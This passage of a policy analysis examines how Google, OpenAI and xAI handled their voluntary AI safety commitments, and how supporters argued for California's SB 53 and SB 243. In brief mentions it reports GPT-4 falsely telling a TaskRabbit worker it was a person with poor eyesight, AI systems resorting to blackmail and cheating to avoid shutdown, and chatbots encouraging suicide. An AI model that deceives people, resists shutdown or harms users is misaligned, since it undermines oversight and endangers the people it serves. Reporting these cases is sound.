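Under the first Seoul commitment, companies assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The signatories defined "frontier AI" but not "deploy", so it is unclear whether the experimental release counts as deployment. If it doesn't, the next release that might count is the April 16 preview.

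| Question | If Google deployed on March 25 | If Google deployed on April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Google test the model first? | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| When did the first card appear? | 22 days later | The same day |
| When did the detailed results appear? | 34 days later | 12 days later |
| Did Britain's AI Security Institute have access first? | No | Possibly; Google told TIME only that access came after March 25 |

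March 25 is the better deployment date. An experiment open to anyone with an internet connection exposes the public to the same risks as a finished product, and PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes the preview as essentially the same model. OpenAI had used "deployment" in this broader sense when it released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and wrote in its *GPT-4.5 System Card* that it had evaluated the model's safety "prior to deployment".

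Treating March 25 as the deployment date helps Google's critics less than they might expect, because Google only had to assess the risks by then, and it says it had. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, which undermines much of the purpose of outside testing. But the words "as appropriate" let Google decide whether it needed an outside evaluation before release.

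Publishing the results is a separate promise with no deadline. The White House version is harder for Google to claim an exemption from, because it covers "public releases" and makes no exception for experimental ones. Google's own benchmark claims also make it hard to argue that the model was out of scope. The promise was still in effect after Joe Biden left office, since the companies intended it to last until regulations covered the same issues. But a report that comes a month late still counts as published.

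Critics can fairly reply that a safety report is supposed to inform people before or while they use a model, so a promise to publish one implies publishing it in time. Otherwise a company could wait until the model was obsolete. That is the natural reading of the promise, but it is an inference that Google never accepted. There is also a reasonable argument for allowing some delay, because a developer that must publish on release day may rush its tests.

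In the eighth Seoul commitment, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes, and it did not answer. Google first named outside testers in late August, five months after the release, when it told TIME that the British institute and the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model.

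PauseAI called this an explicit violation, but claimed only that Google had broken the "spirit" of the first commitment. PauseAI was right to treat the two differently, although "explicit" is too strong. The eighth commitment doesn't clearly require a company to name its testers or report on each model separately, so Google could argue that a general description was enough. Still, Google's refusal to answer was hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, so the charge is arguable. With the late model card, Google fell short of what the public could reasonably expect, but it probably didn't breach the wording of the commitments it had signed.

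### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

GPT-4.1 raises a similar problem with the word "frontier". OpenAI released the model to software developers on April 14 without a system card. The next day, a company spokesperson said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

The White House commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and give GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models then on the market. There are two ways to read this:

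- If "current" means July 2023, when the companies signed, the bar stays where GPT-4 set it. GPT-4.1 was probably above it, and OpenAI owed a report.
- If "current" means the day of each release, the bar rises with every new model. GPT-4.1 was probably below it, since OpenAI itself already offered deep research, which ran on an early version of its more advanced o3.

The Seoul definition is somewhat broader because it includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A model can therefore match the best models at one kind of work but trail them at others, and the signatories did not agree on how to classify such a model.

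OpenAI gave a further reason in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. OpenAI said the model introduced no new modalities, such as sound or video, and no new ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

OpenAI's position is reasonable on the second reading, so the charge that it broke a promise is weak. But there was still something to report, because two research teams later found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, meaning more inclined to behave in ways OpenAI did not intend, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT-4.1*. A model can have safety problems that users should know about even if it isn't the most capable on the market. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

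### xAI's framework and Grok 4

The clearest breach was xAI's failure to finish its safety policy on time. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, and in February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, by May 10. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed the deadline, and Wiggers (2025) reported it in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI (2025) dated its finished *Risk Management Framework* August 20, more than three months late.

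xAI may have missed the original Seoul deadline as well. The Midas Project observed that the draft applied only to future models not yet in development, and that it did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. Seoul signatories had promised to explain exactly that. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* therefore counts the delay from February and puts it at six months. Someone who accepts the draft as a framework would count only from May. On either count xAI was late, because it had set the May date itself.

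xAI released its most capable model, Grok 4, during the delay. Musk presented it on the night of July 9, and xAI claimed top benchmark scores for it, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Those claims would have made it hard for xAI to argue, as OpenAI had about GPT-4.1, that the model was not at the frontier. A week later, xAI had still not published a system card, and it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed or would be published. According to KnowTechie, xAI said it had run "dangerous capability evaluations", but it had not released the results.

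TIME reported on August 29 that Grok 4 still had no safety report. That may have been out of date, since xAI issued safety documents that month.

xAI was not among the companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, so the charge over Grok 4 depends on the undated Seoul promise to report capabilities and limitations. In that respect it has the same weakness as the charge against Google. But Google had given a reason for the delay and said that a report was coming, while xAI offered its critics neither.

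### Meta, Anthropic and the choice of cases

A list of failures by three companies could mislead if others had done the same without being noticed. Meta did publish a safety report for Llama 4, its main release that spring, but Nolan and Kahn noted criticism that the report was short and lacked detail. In February, The Midas Project (2025) had also named Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the majority of Seoul signatories that had not fully kept their promise to adopt a framework.

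The complaint about Llama 4 concerns the quality of a document, which is harder to judge than whether one exists. The White House text lists the topics a report should cover but doesn't specify how much a company must write about each.

Fortune's and TIME's coverage of these cases does not list Anthropic among the offenders. That is weak evidence of a clean record, because journalists report the lapses they hear about and do not audit every release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded companies on a wide range of safety practices and ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, but no company scored above a D for planning against existential risks.

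OpenAI had published one system card late and declined to write another, but the institute gave it credit for sharing details of outside evaluations and for being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. A missing document is a poor measure of a company's overall safety, and a campaigner who named OpenAI for GPT-4.1 would have been criticizing one of the better performers in the index.

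### Who made the accusations

Reporters and watchdogs brought most of these cases to public attention, but employees of other AI companies also criticized the release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek all usually published system cards. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's launch "reckless", according to Futurism. Both were well placed to know the industry's norms, but they worked for xAI's rivals, and OpenAI had itself released a model without a system card three months earlier.

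The most prominent accusation by legislators came from Britain, where the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on August 29. Its volunteers had emailed members of Parliament asking them to sign. TIME counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, some of whom sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

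The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and rejected its defense that the release was experimental. They asked Google to:

- define deployment so that it includes any model the public can use
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- state which governments and outside groups tested each model, and when.

They insisted that the dispute was not about "semantics or technicalities", but two of their three requests were for a definition and a timetable, the two things missing from the Seoul text. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British institute.

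Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because it was nearby. DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group also wanted a law, and PauseAI wrote in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page announcing a protest for June 30, that holding Google accountable would help future AI regulation pass. The British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, and Miller called for "real regulation" to replace company pledges.

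### What a legislator can infer

Whether or not Google broke its promise, the case supports a law that defines its terms and sets a deadline. Either a public promise to two governments was not enough to make one of the world's largest companies publish on time, or the promise was so loose that Google could keep it while hundreds of millions of people had access to an undocumented model. Bankston made a similar point in April, telling Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies "can't shirk".

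The release of GPT-4.1 supports the same inference about scope. Under a voluntary promise, the developer decides whether its model is at the frontier and can announce that decision after the launch. The developer may also change a stated schedule. In April, Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". By May 9, it had replaced that sentence with one saying it might update its model cards from time to time.

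Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that OpenAI and Google both published their safety reports within about five weeks of release, under pressure from critics and without a statute, and that nobody showed the delays had hurt anyone. The cases are evidence that the promises were badly drafted. That is a reason for a law only if safety reports are worth requiring, which depends on the argument that frontier models are hazardous.

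SB 53 as enacted supplies much of what the promises lacked. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and deployment generally means making the model available to others. A computing threshold, not the developer, determines which models count. However, the definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might try to argue that an experimental release is exempt.

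The law also covers substantially modified versions of existing models, which may be just as contentious. Model Republic describes a later case in which Google updated Deep Think, its reasoning system, and relied on safety evaluations of the earlier version. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

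xAI's behavior after SB 53 passed is modest evidence that a legal duty gets more attention than a promise. xAI (2025) updated its framework on December 30, two days before the law took effect, and declared that it complied with the act. Unlike its promise to publish by May 10, that declaration is one the Attorney General can test.

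## How supporters argued for SB 53, January to September 2025

In the letters that committee staff reproduced, supporters of SB 53 argued that the governor's own experts had recommended the bill's main provisions and that developers had already promised most of what it required. The letters did not mention that Google had published a safety report late, that OpenAI had declined to write one or that xAI had missed its own deadline, although supporters could have cited all three cases by the summer of 2025. In September, one witness came close to accusing a company but did not name it.

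### A whistleblower bill first

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and until July it was a much smaller bill. It protected employees of AI developers who reported serious dangers and created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but it did not require developers to publish safety frameworks or test results. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it a slimmed-down version of Wiener's failed bill.

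Supporters could most easily have cited a named failure when discussing whistleblowing. OpenAI's exit agreements had been in the news the year before and had probably shaped the whistleblower clauses of SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, includes a letter in which the bill's sponsors wrote that companies "in general" use broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which could keep employees from telling the government about a danger. This describes the industry rather than a particular case, so it does not count even as an unnamed reference.

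In the letter, the sponsors listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft as companies that already let employees report dangers internally. They used these examples to show that the bill would require little and would "codify what is an emerging industry norm", even though OpenAI was the company best known for silencing its staff.

In the same analysis, Wiener did blame the new federal administration, writing that it was "shredding the guardrails" that protected Americans from AI's risks. The campaign also began criticizing Congress in July, after the Senate dropped a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years, so a campaign can evidently have an opponent without singling out a developer.

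The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 12 to 0 on July 1, with three Republicans in favor, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). These votes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition in April and members were voting on provisions about whistleblowers and a computing cluster. Wiener did not add the duties that make SB 53 a frontier AI law until a week after the July 1 vote.

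### The governor's experts as the main authority

The new version required large developers to publish safety protocols and test results and to report serious incidents. Newsom's Working Group had issued its final report three weeks earlier, and supporters based their case on it. The Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill to the report point by point in a letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its July analysis.

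| What the Working Group recommended | What SB 53 did, according to its supporters |
|---|---|
| Openness about risks and how developers reduce them | Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety protocol |
| Openness about tests done before release | They must publish the results of those tests with each new model |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | They must report serious incidents to the Attorney General, and members of the public may do so |
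| Protection for employees who report dangers that break no law | Employees may report catastrophic risks as well as violations of the bill |

Arguing from the expert report's principles was a good way to approach Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill for lack of evidence. He had chosen the experts, so he would have found it awkward to reject their principles. The argument also made no claims about any company's conduct that opponents could dispute. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had to argue that the bill departed from the report, which they quoted almost as often as the supporters did.

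For the fourth point, the supporters quoted the Working Group's remark that some risky actions break no law, but replaced its example with an ellipsis. The example was a hypothetical company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. Two former employees had said OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4 in India. The supporters may have cut the example only to save space, but this removed the only offender in the passage.

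Supporters also repeated the codification argument from 2024, and pointed out that developers were managing serious risks without any duty to tell the public how they did so or to report serious incidents. That complaint is about a gap in the law and would hold even if every developer behaved perfectly.

The sponsors did name developers when they addressed the press. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, announced on July 9 that the bill codified voluntary commitments by "Meta, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic". None of the nine supporters quoted in the release accused a developer of anything. Yoshua Bengio mentioned evidence that AI systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. The blackmail example probably came from Anthropic's tests of Claude, but he attributed the behavior to "frontier AI systems". In April, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project had questioned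 Google's commitment to timely safety reports, but in the July release he said only that SB 53 would let Californians see how developers keep their systems secure.

### Evidence from developers, and one telling example

Committee staff named more companies than the sponsors did, mostly as sources of evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited warnings from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that the Working Group had collected. It also described an episode from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, in which the model tried during testing to hire a person through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When asked whether it was a bot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Staff cited this as an example of a rudimentary ability to evade human oversight and did not suggest that OpenAI had been careless.

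Staff also limited the bill to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, a threshold they took from a proposal Anthropic had made earlier that month.

The committee's plan for penalties shows more clearly how it regarded missing documents. Staff proposed three tiers, based on whether a violation was knowing and whether it endangered life or created a catastrophic risk. Their example of a violation in the lowest tier was "the late publication of a required report". A developer would have had 30 days to correct such a violation before the state could penalize it.

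Critics had complained that spring that Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Staff cited the card elsewhere in the same analysis, but only for its warning about cyberattacks. They may not have known about the delay, or may have thought it irrelevant. Either way, they ranked an unknowing lapse of that kind as the mildest offense under the bill, which suggests that accusing Google would have added little to their case.

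The committee approved the bill on July 16. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the vote as 9 to 0, while the committee later recorded it as 10 to 0. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, explained that developers would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them". Her explanation didn't depend on any developer having already broken a protocol.

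### The hearing of September 11

The bill returned to the same committee in September because Wiener had substantially amended it on the Assembly floor. Each side could again call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' transcript. Wiener opened by citing the veto of SB 1047 and the Working Group's report. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, then came closest of anyone at the hearing to an accusation. He said that Attorney General Rob Bonta had recently pointed out "in a letter to a large AI developer" that the industry "simply is not where it needs to be" on safety.

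The developer was almost certainly OpenAI. In a letter to the company on September 5, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had raised the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, both of which followed long conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was where it needed to be on safety. Billen used almost the same words but applied them only to the industry.

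Billen's remark referred to a real document about a particular company without naming the company, though anyone who had followed the news that week could have identified it. No member asked which company he meant. He used the attorney general's authority to support a claim about all developers, which suited a bill that would bind them all. If he had named OpenAI, a legislator could have asked why the state should not deal with OpenAI alone.

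The letter was also a poor match for SB 53 because it mainly concerned harm to individual users, especially children, whereas the bill dealt with catastrophic risks. Billen went on to say that many companies had publicly committed to basic safety testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". He did not claim that the bill would have prevented the deaths or that any company had broken its promises.

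The second witness, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, spoke only about CalCompute. She said Stanford had 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. As in 2024, her organization named a company when discussing the concentration of computing power.

Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked most of the questions:

- How could legislators know that they would not stifle innovation?
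- What was the worst scenario the bill was meant to prevent?
- Would malicious people obey the law anyway?
- Why were the large platforms not taking a position?

Wiener answered the first by reversing the usual account of focusing events. He said that if the state did nothing and "something goes badly awry", the reaction would be strong enough to crush innovation. On this view, the risk of a scandal is a reason to legislate beforehand, because a law written afterward might be worse for the industry.

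As the worst scenario, he described models that help create weapons or shut down the banking system or the electric grid. He said these concerns had "come out from the labs", citing the developers' own disclosures without naming the developers. He also said models had tried to get children to kill themselves, but conceded that such cases might fall outside the bill's definitions. Again he named no company, although the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI over their son's suicide two weeks earlier.

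On the third question, Wiener said it was "great" that the large developers had "all committed to take safety steps". He then named Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that should carry heavier duties than startups. Giving the whole industry credit for its promises made the bill seem modest. He did not mention that xAI had finished its promised safety framework three months late only weeks earlier, though this would have been a natural moment to do so.

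He declined to guess why the platforms were silent. The only other questions came from Joe Patterson, who asked how the law would apply to companies outside California. Nobody asked for an example of misconduct, just as nobody had at the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047.

The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows Dixon voting in favor, Macedo against, and Patterson and DeMaio not voting. Macedo had supported the smaller bill on July 1. Her reasons for voting no are unclear because she did not speak at the September hearing. The next day the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature (2025).

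### Anthropic's endorsement

A lobbyist for Anthropic also spoke in support on September 11, but gave only her name, her client and its position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the hearing, gives the company's reasons. Anthropic would have preferred federal rules, but it wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It approved of SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

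Anthropic praised its competitors when it argued for SB 53, even though it had a commercial reason to point out their lapses and critics had identified several that year. It wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted "similar approaches". It did not mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was late or that GPT-4.1 had none. It left Meta and xAI off its list without explaining why, but the omission is too slight to count as criticism.

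Anthropic also explained why a law was necessary if developers already did what it required. As models became more powerful, it wrote, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A law would remove that temptation for everyone. Ari Kagan had made a similar argument for SB 1047, but it was more persuasive coming from a company that was itself competing.

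Anthropic's support was also partly self-interested. It already published long system cards, so a duty to publish them would mean little extra work for Anthropic and more for competitors that did not. That does not make its argument wrong, and a legislator worried about compliance costs could reasonably give Anthropic's view more weight than an advocacy group's, because Anthropic would bear those costs.

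The table sorts the developers that supporters named in these documents and at the September hearing. The last column includes companies that supporters cited for having already made the relevant promises or adopted the practices.

| Speaker or document | Accused | Source of evidence | Lobbyist | Example of coverage or existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' letter, April | None | None | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft |
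| Encode AI's release, July | None | None | None | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Secure AI Project and allies, July | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic's letter, September | None | None | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Wiener, September 11 | None | None | None | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Billen, September 11 | None by name (one unnamed reference) | None | None | None |

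Olle's comparison of Microsoft with Stanford fits none of the columns because it concerned neither safety nor the bill's scope. Supporters may have been blunter at the April and July hearings or in floor speeches than in writing. Still, a supporter could have modeled a committee letter on any of these examples without accusing anyone.

This is strong evidence against the claim that campaigns need to cite named developers' failures. Newsom's statement on signing the bill doesn't support that claim either. He said that California could protect its communities while letting the AI industry thrive, and he didn't accuse any developer.

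### What reporters added

When Wiener announced the July amendments, TechCrunch reported that Google had delayed its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and that OpenAI had published none for GPT-4.1. The article presented these lapses as background to a bill that would make such reports compulsory. A legislator or aide who read it would have learned about two failures that the supporters' letters did not mention.

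This arrangement let the sponsors stay on good terms with companies whose acquiescence they wanted, while journalists explained why promises might not be enough. Some of the accusers also supported the bill. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of registered supporters included The Midas Project, which caught xAI's missed deadline, and AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI labs.

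There is no evidence, however, that anyone planned this division of labor. Each group may have been doing its usual work. Reporters look for recent examples to explain why a bill matters, and watchdogs publish the lapses they find. Sponsors who want a governor's signature have reason to quote the governor's report. Woodside's restraint in July could have been deliberate or just the normal tone of a press release.

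The press coverage gives some support to the view that developers' lapses will inevitably come up. They entered the wider debate without the sponsors' help, though in the hearing room only Billen referred to them, and he did so without naming a developer. A campaigner who prefers not to accuse anyone can therefore expect reporters to ask about specific companies, though legislators may never ask.

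### From the veto to the signature

In the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave critics new reasons to doubt voluntary promises. These lapses may have contributed to his change in position, but other things also changed that year, so the lapses can't be assumed to be the cause.

Accusations against developers were not new in 2025. Newsom had received the letter from OpenAI's former employees, with its five charges, before he vetoed SB 1047. Supporters of SB 53, which he signed, made no comparable charge in their letters. Comparing these two bills alone does not show whether accusations help or hurt a bill's chances.

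A great deal else had changed too.

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| New state board | Yes | No |
| Penalties | A share of the cost of the computing power used for training, up to 10 percent and then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation |
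| Expert report commissioned by Newsom | None | Supporters used it as the basis for the bill |
| Developers' public positions | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic thought it probably beneficial after amendments | Anthropic supported it; the other large developers registered no position with the committee |

Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot isolate the effect of the developers' conduct, because at least seven other things also differed, and most of them made SB 53 easier to sign. A governor who objected to the burden of SB 1047 could have signed SB 53 even if every developer had published every document on time.

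The bill also became weaker on its way through the Assembly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes between July and September included:

- removing the outside audits that the committee had added for 2030
- raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
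- taking away the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers
- letting developers send their assessments of models used internally to a state office in confidence, where they would previously have had to publish them
- dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Billen told the committee that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Those negotiations are the best-documented explanation for why Newsom signed the bill. In 2025 Wiener got and used the early input from Newsom that he had lacked in 2024.

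Developers also influenced the text. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode, AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider how they might be harmed if the law protected insiders who revealed proprietary information. Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the law. The April version protected any employee of a covered developer, but the final version protects only those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

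Open opposition was milder than it had been to SB 1047. In September 2025 the committee listed five organizations against SB 53, down from 19 for SB 1047, and four that would oppose it unless Wiener amended it, up from two. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber of Commerce's representative, had attacked SB 1047 at length, but she kept her testimony on SB 53 "very brief" and thanked Wiener for his work. Her coalition still objected to the penalties, the reporting deadlines and the focus on large companies, and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

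The missing documents may partly explain why the companies were quiet. A company that had just failed to publish a safety report would have looked bad campaigning against a duty to publish one. If so, naming companies had an effect even though nobody repeated the names in committee. But the companies also had a simpler reason to hold back, since the bill asked for much less than SB 1047 and was getting weaker. Nothing in the hearing or the committee's analyses favors one explanation over the other.

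A better test would look for a specific change that someone attributed to a specific lapse, as Bauer-Kahan did when she attributed SB 1047's whistleblower amendment to the silencing of insiders. The most likely candidate is the rule that developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model, because the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have broken it if the law had applied then. But supporters credited that rule to the Working Group and did not mention Google.

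### The companion-chatbot bill

Supporters of SB 243, which California's legislature also passed that month, campaigned very differently. The bill, by Senator Steve Padilla, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine.

Megan Garcia campaigned alongside Padilla. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She had sued the company that October, three months before Padilla introduced his bill. The campaign therefore had a named company, a victim and a grieving parent from the start. It gained a second named company in August, shortly before the final votes, when the Raine family sued OpenAI.

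Newsom signed the bill on October 13. In his statement, he referred to "horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by technology but did not name the companies. He had said nothing similar about SB 53, whose supporters had no victims to cite.

The idea that a campaign needs to cite named developers' failures fits SB 243 much better than SB 53. In the case of SB 243, harm had already happened, families blamed particular products for it, and the bill's requirements addressed the kind of failure they described. Supporters of SB 53 could have criticized Google or xAI over late or missing model cards, but they had no comparable victims who could testify at a hearing.

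Even here it is hard to say how much the companies' names mattered, because Garcia's story gave legislators both a child's death and an accused company, and the death was surely more moving. Her story also did not persuade every legislator. When the Assembly privacy committee voted on SB 243 on July 8, Dixon supported the bill and DeMaio opposed it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2025).

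On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Bauer-Kahan, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Its supporters had cited the same deaths. Newsom wrote that he shared the bill's aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors' use of these tools. He objected to the bill's scope, as he had with SB 1047, even though the campaign for AB 1064 had named companies and involved bereaved families.

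## What naming a developer costs, and which developers escape it

On October 10, 2025, eleven days after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI demanded documents including all of his private communications about SB 53, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Several other critics of OpenAI had also received subpoenas.

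### What OpenAI demanded

The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk over the company's original nonprofit mission and its governance. OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk on April 9 (OpenAI, 2025). Encode was not a party to the case, but it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also criticized OpenAI's plan to restructure, which opponents feared would weaken the nonprofit's control over the business. In early August, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025).

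*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, includes the full text of OpenAI's nine requests to Calvin. Most concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. Three went further:

- a record of everyone who had funded Encode, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any about coordination with Musk.

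Calvin said the demands covered his messages to California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode refused to hand over anything, saying Musk did not fund it. The San Francisco Standard had reported on the subpoenas in September, before Newsom signed the bill, but focused on supposed links to Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The request about SB 53 drew wide attention only after Calvin's posts.

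At least seven nonprofits have disclosed subpoenas from OpenAI, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They include the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, received a subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. He said that, in practice, OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

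Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He described a demand for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers on both sides expect to narrow. He also said the law firm's usual vendor had called Calvin to arrange a time before sending the deputy. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

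Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was not satisfied. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his career. He took no position on SB 53. He thought the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements should have taught the company that it could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

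### Why Encode and the others received subpoenas

Encode received its subpoenas after all three possible causes: its brief in the Musk lawsuit, its criticism of the restructuring and its work on SB 53. Comparing Encode with the other recipients helps to separate these causes. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee and litigator, made that comparison, but he was not neutral because he had worked with several of the groups against the restructuring.

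| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Musk lawsuit | OpenAI issued the subpoenas in that case, and most of its requests to Calvin mention Musk | Page found that three recipients, including The Midas Project, had filed no brief in the case |
| Criticism of the restructuring | All four groups that Page examined had campaigned against it | OpenAI says it suspected that a competitor was behind the criticism |
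| Work on SB 53 | OpenAI asked Calvin for all his documents about the bill while the legislature was considering it | The Midas Project also supported the bill, but Johnston's subpoena does not mention it |

Criticism of the restructuring best explains which groups OpenAI chose, and the Musk lawsuit gave it the legal means. OpenAI's demand to Calvin covered SB 53 among other subjects, but that bill does not explain the wider pattern. But Page reported that OpenAI had also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, so its interest in its critics' lobbying went beyond one bill.

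OpenAI's motive remains in dispute. Kwon is right that a litigant may seek evidence from people outside the case, and Page accepted that OpenAI could seek information relevant to its claims against Musk. But a request for every document about SB 53 covers much that has nothing to do with Musk. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He also suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them loosely. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had criticized how OpenAI gathered evidence, but he described that criticism as broader than his own case, so it does not settle whether his subpoena was improper.

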